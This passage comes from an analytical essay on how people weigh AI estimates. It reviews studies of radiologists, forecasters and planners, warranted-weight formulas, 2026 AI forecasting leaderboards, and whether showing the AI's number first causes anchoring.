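An ideal reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, counting as the AI's evidence only what it adds to the radiologist's own information. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. Suppose a radiologist would say 20% on her own, and the AI provides separate evidence that is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. She should end at 50%, but with the estimated weights she ends at about 30%. The 0.26 isn't comparable with the 0.39 from the meta-analysis, because it applies to evidence rather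 than to the distance between two probabilities.

The radiologists' other error was double counting. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This can move estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI predicts a 30% chance that this patient has it. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence for the condition. But suppose the radiologist sees a shadow that would normally lead the AI to predict 60%. The 30% should then lower her estimate. If she compares the 30% only with the 10%, she raises her estimate instead.

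The researchers calculate that ignoring the overlap would point a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. In another quarter of cases, ignoring the overlap would point the radiologist in the right direction without exaggerating the evidence, and seeing the prediction reduced the error by 9.5 points.

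This result supports the case that people use AI too little, but underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some answers worse. A radiologist whose only mistake was to underweight the AI would still move in the right direction and end up better off. Persuading radiologists to rely on the AI more would correct the underweighting, but it would also magnify their moves in the wrong direction.

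The estimates depend on some assumptions, because the researchers did not observe what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray and had to infer it from the probabilities she gave without the AI. They also did not register this part of the analysis in advance. The estimates describe typical behaviour, but individual radiologists varied, and 48% of them did better with the AI.

### Forecasters and a line on a chart

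Forecasters of world events gave a machine's forecasts even less weight. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) analysed a platform where volunteers forecast political and economic quantities over about seven months, such as the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on a particular day. Everyone saw a chart of past values and divided 100% probability among two to five possible ranges. A randomly chosen group also saw a statistical model's forecast, drawn as a continuation of the chart's line.

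The researchers did not ask participants for estimates before showing the model's forecast, so they inferred how much weight participants gave it by comparing the two groups' answers. The average weight was 0.14.

People gave the model about 0.06 more weight when it confirmed what they already believed. The researchers counted a model's forecast as confirming if it leaned the same way as the group's forecast and was more extreme. If the group was at 70%, a model forecast of 85% would count as confirming, but one of 55% would not. Less skilled forecasters showed this preference more strongly and gave the model less weight overall, about 0.07 compared with 0.15 for more skilled forecasters.

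It isn't clear that 0.14 was too low. The model only extrapolated from past values, and it was not generally better than the people. In the researchers' simulations, more trust in the model improved accuracy on questions where the model did well, but reduced it by at least as much where the model did badly. The estimate also can't show whether people distrusted the model or were sure of their own view. A better model might deserve more weight, and people might give it more.

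Although people gave the model's number this little weight, their forecasts were more similar when they had it, with a variance of 0.052 compared with 0.073 without it. An AI can therefore make people's forecasts more alike even when they use it too little.

### Would the same people change a pre-filled number?

In most of these studies, people recorded their own estimate before seeing the AI's, so they may have anchored on their first number or felt committed to it. The low weights they gave the AI's number may not apply when the answer box already contains it, because people have not yet committed to an estimate of their own.

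| Study | Procedure | Weight on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Own-first | 0.39 |
| Zonca and colleagues | Own-first | 0.36 and 0.35 |
| *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* | Own-first | 0.38 and 0.41 for AI |
| Noti and Chen, advice every time | Own-first | 0.32 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 35 radiologists | Own-first | Not calculated |
| Agarwal and colleagues, other 192 radiologists | Default-first | Not calculated |
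| Abeliuk and colleagues | Default-first | 0.14 |

In the experiments by Harvey and Fischer, Yaniv and Kleinberger, Soll and Larrick, and Logg and colleagues, participants also gave their own estimate before seeing advice. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly measured whether people chose to use an algorithm, not how far they revised an estimate.

People also discounted the AI's number in studies that showed it to them first, so having already recorded their own estimate can't fully explain the discounting. The forecasters on the platform gave the model the lowest weight, although they could see its forecast before they answered. The estimate that radiologists underweight the AI is based on the 33 radiologists in Vietnam as well as the 35 who recorded their own judgments first. However, the forecasters saw the model's forecast as a line on a chart and had to enter their own probabilities. None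 of these studies tested whether people give a number more weight when it is already in the answer box than when it appears as advice.

Pre-filling the AI's number should increase the average weight people give it, because some people don't bother to change what is in the box. Such a person keeps her own estimate in an own-first procedure, giving the AI a weight of 0, but submits the AI's estimate when it is pre-filled, giving it a weight of 1. Suppose 30% of people never revise and everyone else gives the AI a weight of 0.55. The mean weight is then 0.39 in the own-first procedure and 0.69 with the pre-filled number, even though people's opinions of the AI are the same in both.

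## The case that moving toward the AI's number is learning

Whether 0.39 or 0.69 is the better average weight depends on how accurate the AI is. If moving toward good evidence is learning, researchers need to work out how far people should have moved before calling the movement anchoring.

### How far a person should move

Suppose a person and an AI estimate the same probabilities, and neither is too high or too low on average. The person's errors have a standard deviation of *h*, the AI's have a standard deviation of *a*, and the correlation between them is *r*. If the person gives the AI's estimate a weight of *w*, the mean squared error of the final answer is

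(1 − *w*)²*h*² + *w*²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rha*

At the lowest point of this curve its slope is zero:

−2(1 − *w*)*h*² + 2*wa*² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*rha* = 0

Solving for *w* gives the warranted weight, the one that minimises the person's error:

*w* = (*h*² − *rha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*)

For example, let *h* be 0.20 and *a* be 0.10, so that the person typically misses by 20 points and the AI by 10. If their errors are unrelated, the warranted weight is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. If the correlation is 0.5, the weight is 0.03 / 0.03 = 1, and the person should adopt the AI's number, because their own estimate amounts to the AI's estimate plus noise and adds no information.

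| Person's typical error | AI's typical error | Warranted weight, *r* = 0 | Warranted weight, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 points | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 points | 10 points | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 points | 10 points | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A higher correlation shifts weight toward the more accurate of the two. If they are equally accurate, each gets a weight of 0.5 at any correlation below 1.

People who give an AI's estimate too little weight can end up with larger errors than if they had copied it. Suppose a person's typical error is 20 points, the AI's is 10, and the two are uncorrelated. Giving the AI's estimate the best weight reduces the person's error to 8.9 points. Copying the AI gives an error of 10 points, and using 0.39, the weight people typically give to advice, gives 12.8. These figures apply to one person's answer. If many people see the same AI estimate and someone averages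 their answers, the best weight for each person is too high for the group.

Nobody observes the true probability of a strike, but researchers can still calculate the warranted weight from outcomes. Using outcomes in place of true probabilities adds the same unforeseeable part to *h*², *a*² and *rha*, and it cancels. The formula then becomes

*w* = ½ + (person's Brier score − AI's Brier score) / (2*D*)

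where *D* is the mean squared difference between the person's forecasts and the AI's. A small gap in accuracy matters a great deal when the two forecasts are usually close together.

### Reliance that researchers called anchoring

Rastogi and colleagues argued in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022) that when people work with an AI, they anchor on its output and fail to explore alternatives. Collins examined their two experiments in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025) and argued that the results could equally come from sensible use of advice.

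In one experiment, online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class while they could see an AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases that matched this figure. For the 36 test cases, they reversed eight of the AI's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each student. Those with 25 seconds disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than those with less time, which fits the anchoring account.

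Collins points out that this effect was barely significant and that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The measure also records only whether a worker agreed with the AI, so it cannot distinguish workers who started from the AI's answer and adjusted too little from those who deferred to it unless they saw a good reason not to.

Time pressure should also make an ideal reasoner rely on the AI more. People make less accurate estimates when they have less time to study a case, which raises *h* and therefore the warranted weight. If a shorter limit increased a person's typical error from 15 to 20 points, and the AI's separate error stayed at 10, the warranted weight would rise from 0.69 to 0.80. This could also explain why Rosbach's pathologists gave the AI more weight when they had only ten seconds, and why the less experienced ones relied on it more.

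In the other experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained the AI without three facts that the workers could see, including how many hours each student studied. The AI was now about 60% accurate, but they again told workers it was 85% accurate. When the AI was wrong, workers without its help were more accurate than workers who had it, and the researchers took this as evidence of harm from anchoring.

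Collins objects that workers could have avoided this harm only by ignoring the AI completely. Anyone who gives an AI's predictions some weight will do worse when it is wrong and better when it is right. The workers with AI help did much better on the cases it got right. Changes to the procedure that led workers to follow fewer wrong predictions also led them to follow fewer right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed.

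Given what the researchers had told them, the workers had good reason to defer to the AI. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time, believes the AI is right 85% of the time, and has no reason to think they make the same mistakes. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is proportional to 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, and the chance that the worker is right is proportional to 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09, so the odds are nearly four to one in the AI's favour. If she had known that the AI was only 60% accurate, she would have had even odds. Her mistake would be about the AI's accuracy, and better information would correct it.

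Collins argues that people usually move too little toward the AI's number. He reanalysed data from Dietvorst and colleagues' 2018 study and found that people who could change ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate, while people who could adjust the forecasts within a limit left overall accuracy unchanged. He also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This could happen because people rely too little on a better AI or too much on a worse one, so the result can't show which mistake is more common.

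### Experiments that could tell the two apart

A default that people know is random has a warranted weight of zero, so any movement toward it is anchoring. But people may dismiss a random number more easily than an AI's estimate, as they seem to have done in some of the dice experiments. A better design would show everyone the AI's real estimate beside the answer box and start the box at a value people know is random. Suppose the AI's estimate is 30%, and the box starts at 10% for one group and 50% for another. If the groups average 34% and 42%, the 8-point difference is anchoring rather than learning, and dividing it by the 40-point gap between the starting values gives an anchoring index of 0.2.

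Researchers could also vary the AI's accuracy and tell people how accurate it is. If people are learning, they should give the AI more weight when it is more accurate and none when it is useless. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues offers a rough version of this test, since people gave more weight to advisers who sounded better. They gave poor advisers a weight of 0.32, which could reflect learning rather than anchoring, because 0.31 is the best weight for an adviser whose typical error is one and a half times the judge's, if their errors are unrelated. An adviser who knows nothing would provide a clearer test, since people who are learning should then give the advice no weight.

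The most direct test compares the observed weight with the warranted one over many questions. Noti and Chen's study of criminal defendants nearly allows this comparison. The algorithm's Brier score was about 0.083 better than people's unaided score. The warranted weight was 0.96 if people's probabilities typically differed from the algorithm's by 30 points, and 0.76 if they differed by 40. Both are far above 0.32, the algorithm's measured influence on people who always saw its number.

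This comparison uses outcomes that the participants had not seen, so it can show that people would have done better with a different weight, but not that their choice was unreasonable. Rastogi's workers relied on the AI more than its real accuracy justified, but its advertised accuracy would have justified that much reliance.

### When people don't know how reliable the AI is

Outside the laboratory, people often know little about how accurate an AI is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to AI advice in that situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, which here means how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth.) They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's assessment, either "More likely Over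 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of first and final estimates.

Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's advice, using a slider with no preset value. Because the AI gave a verbal recommendation instead of a probability, the usual measure, weight on advice, can't be calculated, but the size of each revision can.

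On average, beliefs moved 7 points toward the recommendation. They did not move in 78.6% of cases, and 8.5% of participants never changed an answer. People mostly kept their first belief when the AI agreed with them. Average movement was close to zero when the AI recommended "Over 21" and the first belief was above 62%, or when it recommended "Under 21" and the first belief was below 31%.

People moved most when the AI contradicted a confident belief. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI said "Over 21". Those who started just below 50% moved about 8 points.

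Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives nearly the opposite pattern. The AI recommended "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so that recommendation was 2.75 times as likely for someone over 21. If it is separate evidence, it should move a belief of 2.5% to only 6.6%, and a belief of 45% to 69%. By this standard, confident people moved too far and unsure people did not move far enough.

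However, the calculation uses people's first beliefs as stated. About 14% of those beliefs were between 96% and 100%, although people's first answers were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time. Someone who suspects she is overconfident has good reason to move further from her first number than Bayes' rule implies.

Kovach and colleagues compared three models of how people revised their beliefs. A flexible version of Bayes' rule, in which people can give too much or too little weight to the AI's evidence and to their own belief, captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's revisions when fitted to all the data. The "contraction rule", in which people move a fixed share of the way toward a belief that represents the recommendation, captured 91%.

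The third model, "weighted inertial updating", also captured 91%, with only one adjustable number. In this model, people keep a belief that already agrees with the recommendation. Otherwise, they move part of the way to the nearest belief that would agree, which is 50%. The estimated share of that distance was 0.56, so a person who starts at 10% and hears "Over 21" ends at about 32%. A version that let the agreement point differ from 50% captured 95%. In a direct comparison with this version, the Bayesian model still described 38% of participants better.

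If the AI gives an exact probability, inertial updating becomes the familiar fixed weight on advice, because the AI's number is then the only belief consistent with the advice. The experiment did not test that case. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the data from Agarwal's radiologists, who did see probabilities, and found signs of the same pattern, in which people move further when the AI contradicts a belief they hold confidently.

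Telling participants how accurate the AI was made little difference. Half of them learned its overall accuracy, about 76%, and its accuracy for each age group. They revised their beliefs in much the same way as the others, perhaps because the others had already guessed its accuracy at 67% on average. Both groups relied on the AI too little. Their final answers were on the right side of 50% in 66% of cases, and the AI was more accurate than 91% of participants even after they had seen its advice.

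Accuracy figures like these don't determine what a perfect reasoner would believe. She would also need to know how often the AI says "Over 21" for people who look like the person in the photograph. If a beard had misled both her and the AI, their agreement would be weak evidence. Without that information, she has to assume something about how the AI's errors relate to her own, and different assumptions justify different answers. Kovach and colleagues show that any move from one belief to another is justified under some assumption, as long as both beliefs are above 0% and below 100%. The only firm rule is that someone who is completely certain should never move. Their participants broke this rule, although a person who drags a slider to 0% may just mean "very unlikely".

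If almost any revision can count as rational, then both copying the AI's number and ignoring it can be defended. The view that moving toward the AI's number is learning therefore can't be tested without a record of how often the AI and the person have each been right, and how often they have been wrong together.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

Such records exist for forecasts of world events, and they have changed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that have not yet happened. Tests on past events, by contrast, can overstate accuracy. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a language model's training data may include the outcomes.

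AI systems have overtaken the general public at forecasting. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the median public forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd on the leaderboard within a year. Superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a gap of 0.017.

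By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to compare scores across different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

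On the market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had done worse than that price, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. An AI's probability on these questions may largely repeat what traders already think, so a person who has looked at the market and then moves toward the AI may be counting the traders' view twice.

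The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. It compares the median forecast of ten professional forecasters with that of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals', so zero is a tie. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning they typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened. In spring 2026, they scored −1.25 over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference well within chance.

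Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the summer tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

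How AI compares with a crowd depends on the kind of crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average of several language models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market, where traders react to one another and to news. The paper accepts Schoenegger's earlier finding that language models can match a panel of people who each answer once. The port authority's fifty respondents are closer to such a panel than to a market.

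The best systems are also not typical of AI in general. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, they scored −12.08 against the professionals. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. He adds that AI forecasters have been weaker on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a certain party won an election. He also says that both AI and top human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. The warranted-weight formula is a poor guide for questions about that progress, because it assumes that neither estimate is too low on average.

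### What the leaderboards imply about the weight

A small change in the AI's accuracy can greatly change how much weight its forecast should get. Suppose the superforecasters' median and the best AI's forecast typically differ by 15 points. Given the Brier scores of 2025, the superforecasters should have given the AI a weight of about 0.06. With the gap in Brier scores of early 2026, the weight rises to 0.12, and at equal accuracy it is 0.5. An expert who learned to ignore AI forecasts in 2025 would have been nearly right then, but by the summer of 2026 would have been ignoring half of the available evidence.

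Most other people should give one of the best systems even more weight. Someone whose Brier score is 0.02 worse than the AI's, and who typically differs from it by 15 points, should give it a weight of 0.94. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Jeddi and colleagues showing that the more accurate a language model's forecasts are, the more they correlate with the combined forecasts of people. If the errors are correlated too, a less accurate person has less to add, and a high weight on the AI is more likely to be warranted.

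*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and language models ranked new ventures by predicted success. Combining the best human's ranking with the best model's gave a worse result than using the model's alone. If an equal mixture also had a larger squared error than the model alone, the warranted weight on the model would have to be above 0.75.

These weights are averages over many questions, and a person's accuracy varies from one question to the next. The respondent who is married to a union official may forecast most events much less accurately than the AI, so she should usually give the AI's number a weight near 0.94. On the dockworkers' strike, though, her 5% might typically be off by only 5 points and the AI's 30% by 10. If their errors are unrelated, she should give the AI's number a weight of 0.2 and answer 10%. If she applies her usual weight,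 she will answer 28.5%.

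## Whether people's own information survives, and what the order of asking changes

A person who gives the AI the same weight on every question discards most of her own information on the few questions where she knows something the AI doesn't. She can also make the opposite mistake and double-count the evidence that she and the AI share.

### Two ways to misuse a clue

Both mistakes are easy to see when probabilities are written as odds. Odds of 1:4 mean one chance for and four against, or a probability of 20%. To revise the odds, a person multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, which is how likely that evidence is if the event will happen divided by how likely it is if the event won't.

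Suppose one in five disputes like the one at the port ends in a strike, so the odds start at 1:4. A newspaper reports that talks have broken down, which is four times as likely if a strike is coming as if it isn't. One respondent also knows a docker who has just put off buying a car, which is twice as likely if a strike is coming. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, she should multiply 1:4 by 4 and then by 2, which gives 2:1, or 67%. The AI's estimate uses only the newspaper report, so its odds are 1:1 and the default is 50%.

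If she keeps the default, her clue is lost. If she reaches 67% (odds of 2:1) on her own and then treats the AI's number as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by 4 again, because the AI's evidence raised the odds from 1:4 to 1:1. She ends up at 8:1, or 89%, having counted the newspaper report twice. The radiologists in Agarwal's study made this kind of mistake when they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

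| What she does | Her answer | Expected addition to her Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts each piece of evidence once | 67% | 0 |
| Averages her 67% with the AI's 50% | 58% | 0.007 |
| Keeps the default | 50% | 0.028 |
| Counts the newspaper report twice | 89% | 0.049 |

The same multiplication would have been correct if she hadn't seen the newspaper. Her own odds would then have been 2:4, or 33%, and the AI's evidence would have brought her to 67%. To revise correctly, she has to know what the AI has read, which she can't tell from the 50% alone.

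The weight on advice is a poor measure of double counting. A forecaster who moves from 67% to 89% after seeing the AI's 50% has a weight of −1.33. A researcher who sets negative weights to zero would conclude that she had ignored the AI.

In theory, a default-first procedure makes her task easier. If she knows what the AI has read, she can start from its odds of 1:1 and multiply by 2 for the docker's car. In an own-first procedure, she has to work out how much of the AI's evidence she has already used. But starting with the AI's odds helps only if she then remembers the car and thinks it justifies changing them.

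### Testing for information the AI lacks

A researcher can test whether people's answers contain information the AI's probabilities lack by checking whether those answers predict outcomes among questions with the same AI probability. For example, if the AI's probability was 50% for a set of events, people's answers add information if the events they put at 67% happen more often than those they put at 33%.

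When everyone keeps the default, their answers don't vary and the test finds nothing. Double counting does less damage to the information, even though it reduced accuracy more in the port example. Suppose that in another dispute the newspaper report is the same, but the respondent's clue halves the odds instead of doubling them. The right answer is 33%, but double counting raises hers to 67%. Her two answers, 89% and 67%, are both much too high, but the likelier strike still gets the higher probability. An analyst with enough of her past forecasts could correct them.

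In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a statistical test. They pair cases that look identical to an algorithm, then randomly swap the expert's two predictions within each pair. If the expert knows nothing beyond what the algorithm can see, which case got which prediction is a matter of luck, so swapping should not reduce accuracy on average. They repeat this many times and count how often the swapped predictions do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the expert probably has extra information.

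The researchers tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors decided whom to admit, and the researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days, or go home and have to come back. They compared the doctors' decisions with a standard risk score based on nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure.

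The doctors were less accurate overall than the score. They made the right decision 55% of the time and caught 99% of the patients who needed admission. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of those patients.

Yet the doctors had information that the score lacked. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts. In 44 of these pairs, the doctors admitted only one patient, and only one turned out to need admission. The doctors had admitted the right one in 42 of the 44. They could, for example, ask whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. So even when an AI is more accurate than a person, the person may still have useful information to add.

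This result applies only to those nine facts. An AI that read the whole medical record might have much of the information the doctors had. Researchers can test people against a particular AI by pairing cases to which it gave the same probability. The test also assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes. This assumption is questionable for hospital admissions, although a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on urgent treatment. It is safer for most forecasts of world events.

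Alur, Raghavan and Shah later looked for cases in which people add something to algorithms' predictions (*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, 2024). They compared three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays, some of which showed a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists and the algorithms were about equally accurate overall, but all eight algorithms predicted a collapse on 148 of the X-rays. In this group, the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients whose lungs had not collapsed, but missed 7% to 27% of those whose lungs had.

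These radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so their advantage came from reading it differently, not from having extra facts. Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers judged accuracy, because they counted a lung as collapsed when most of a group of five other radiologists said it was. Still, agreement among several AI systems isn't enough reason to dismiss a person who disagrees with them.

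Alur and colleagues also prove a minimum for how much an expert's predictions can help in a group of cases that no available algorithm can usefully tell apart. A simple formula based on those predictions has a lower mean squared error than the best algorithm, by at least four times the squared covariance between predictions and outcomes. Suppose the event happens in half of such cases, so the best algorithm gives 50% every time and has a Brier score of 0.25. An expert says "yes" to half of the cases, and the event happens in 75% of those and 25% of the rest. The covariance is 0.125, so using the expert's answers lowers the score by 0.0625, to about 0.19.

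People who act on what they know are harder to test, because their actions may change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to college advising at Georgia State University, where an algorithm helped advisers spot students at risk. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and recorded which of 20 actions they took, such as recommending a schedule. The researchers paired students who had looked similar when they enrolled, and tested whether each action predicted a student's grades that term or return the next term. Five of the 20 did, and these made up 67% of all the actions the advisers took.

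The advisers certainly learned things that weren't in any database. One student had a medical condition that ruled out long walks, so the adviser found classes in nearby rooms. But the 67% doesn't show how often such knowledge mattered. Students who already plan to return may be more likely to ask for a schedule. Three of the five actions predicted worse results, perhaps because advisers took them with students who were already in trouble. The researchers also had no record of the algorithm's risk scores, and they paired students by what the university knew at enrolment. An adviser who only reacted to last term's grades, which an algorithm could also have used, might therefore have appeared to have special knowledge.

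None of these studies tested whether people's answers still contain their own information when the AI's number is the default. A researcher could test this by randomly giving half of a group of forecasters an empty answer box and the other half one prefilled with the AI's number. If people's answers add predictive information to the AI's number only when the box starts empty, the default has removed that information from their answers.

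### Asking before or after

Psychologists studied the order of advice long before AI defaults. In *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) examined judges who see advice before forming a view, and called this cueing. As with a default, the worry is that the advice will shape the judge's view.

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice first gave fewer answers close to it than people who made their own estimate first. Those who saw the advice first also had less confidence in it and were more likely to look for other clues. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of the studies, in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, although the researchers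 presented it as one person's answer. People who saw it first tended to settle a little above or below it.

This "push-away" effect is consistent with anchoring. Someone who starts from a number and feels obliged to adjust it will make a good number worse and move too little from a bad one. In another of the studies, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was much too high or too low, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw this advice first stayed too close to it. Those who guessed first were more accurate overall, though both orders gave better answers than no advice.

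The differences were smaller in Fogliato's study of professionals using an AI. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses.

| Fogliato and colleagues | Default-first | Own-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Agreement among radiologists (kappa: 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
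| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, clearer findings only | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, clearer findings only | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Seeing the AI first seems to have helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 94% of findings, the gains outweighed the losses, but the overall difference was only about one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have been 93% accurate, better than either group.

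Findings to which the AI gave a probability near 60% provide better evidence that the order mattered. The AI put a red triangle beside any finding at or above 60%. Findings just above and just below that line should look much alike, so a large jump in diagnoses there suggests that the triangle swayed people. Default-first radiologists diagnosed 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Own-first radiologists diagnosed 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. Some of the jump must come from the X-rays themselves, because own-first radiologists had mostly settled their diagnoses before any triangle appeared. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a rough estimate of the triangle's influence on default-first radiologists.

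That influence was almost entirely limited to non-urgent findings. When the AI flagged one of these, default-first radiologists diagnosed it 76% of the time and own-first radiologists 65%. For urgent findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may have examined urgent findings carefully regardless of the AI's output. With so few participants, though, a couple of unusually trusting radiologists could have produced much of the difference.

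Experiments with members of the public also give mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that when people had to answer first, Green and Chen found a slight gain in accuracy and Buçinca's team found less reliance on the AI's mistakes. An earlier experiment by Fogliato with other colleagues found no difference between the orders. Mixed results are roughly what one would expect if seeing the AI's answer early makes people rely on it more, since the benefit of relying on it depends on how good the AI is.

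Few trials have compared the two orders using probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality, although radiologists worked faster as they got used to the software. But they included the group that answered first without the AI mainly to check their other results, not to find out which order is better.

### Does a recorded answer become harder to give up?

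Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's preserves what they originally thought, but they may then be unwilling to change it. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who gave their own diagnoses first changed only 70 of 10,560 after seeing the AI's estimates. They adopted the AI's view in about one in twenty of the cases where they had disagreed with it. If the radiologists who started from the AI's estimates would have disagreed equally often without help, they adopted its view in perhaps one in five such cases. The radiologists who gave their own diagnoses first did not spend noticeably more time on the task, partly because they often looked only briefly at the AI's estimates.

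In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had one group of students estimate the calories in foods such as an orange, then see five other people's estimates and answer again. The students kept their first answer 52.5% of the time, and their final answers were off by 76 calories on average. Another group saw six estimates without learning what the food was. Their answers were off by 66 calories on average, because they spread their trust more evenly across the estimates. This suggests that the act of recording an answer is not what makes people stick to it.

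In a second experiment, students who knew the name of the food saw all six estimates at once and never recorded a first answer. They were still off by 76 calories, compared with 66 for a new group who didn't know the name. Recording a first answer therefore doesn't seem to have made students less accurate. Once they knew what the food was, they had an opinion, and they favoured the estimates that agreed with it. If that holds for forecasters, a port authority would gain little by not asking for a first answer, and it would lose the record of what people thought on their own.

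The students who didn't know the food did well because their own opinions would have been no better than anyone else's. But preventing the respondent who knows the docker from forming an opinion would remove the clue about the car as well as her stubbornness.

### What happened when businesses tried it

Businesses have worked with something like AI defaults for decades. A company's software forecasts each product's sales from past sales, and planners may change the forecast, perhaps because they know about a coming promotion or a lost customer. The forecasts are quantities, not probabilities, but planners still see the default first, and the eventual sales show whether each change improved the forecast.

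Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 such forecasts and their outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve it more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Their increases were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism.

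A likely explanation is that planners made large changes when they knew something specific, and small ones when they only felt they ought to contribute. The small changes resemble the push-away effect in the photograph experiments. If this explanation is right, strong private information can survive a default because it gives people a reason to make a large change. A weak clue is harder to preserve, since it justifies only a small change, which looks the same as one made just to contribute.

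Planners can double count too. If the sales history includes earlier promotions, the software's forecast may already include part of the next promotion's effect. A planner who then adds the full effect counts that part twice, which could explain some of the excessive increases.

Later studies were less favourable to the planners. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do Experts' Adjustments on Model-Based SKU-Level Forecasts Improve Forecast Quality?*, found that experts' final forecasts at a pharmaceutical company were mostly no better than the model's, and often worse. They suspected the experts put too much weight on their own contribution. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring Forecasting Accuracy*, showed that the result can depend on how one measures error. By the measure they recommended, planners' changes improved accuracy on average, but by some traditional measures the same changes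 reduced it.

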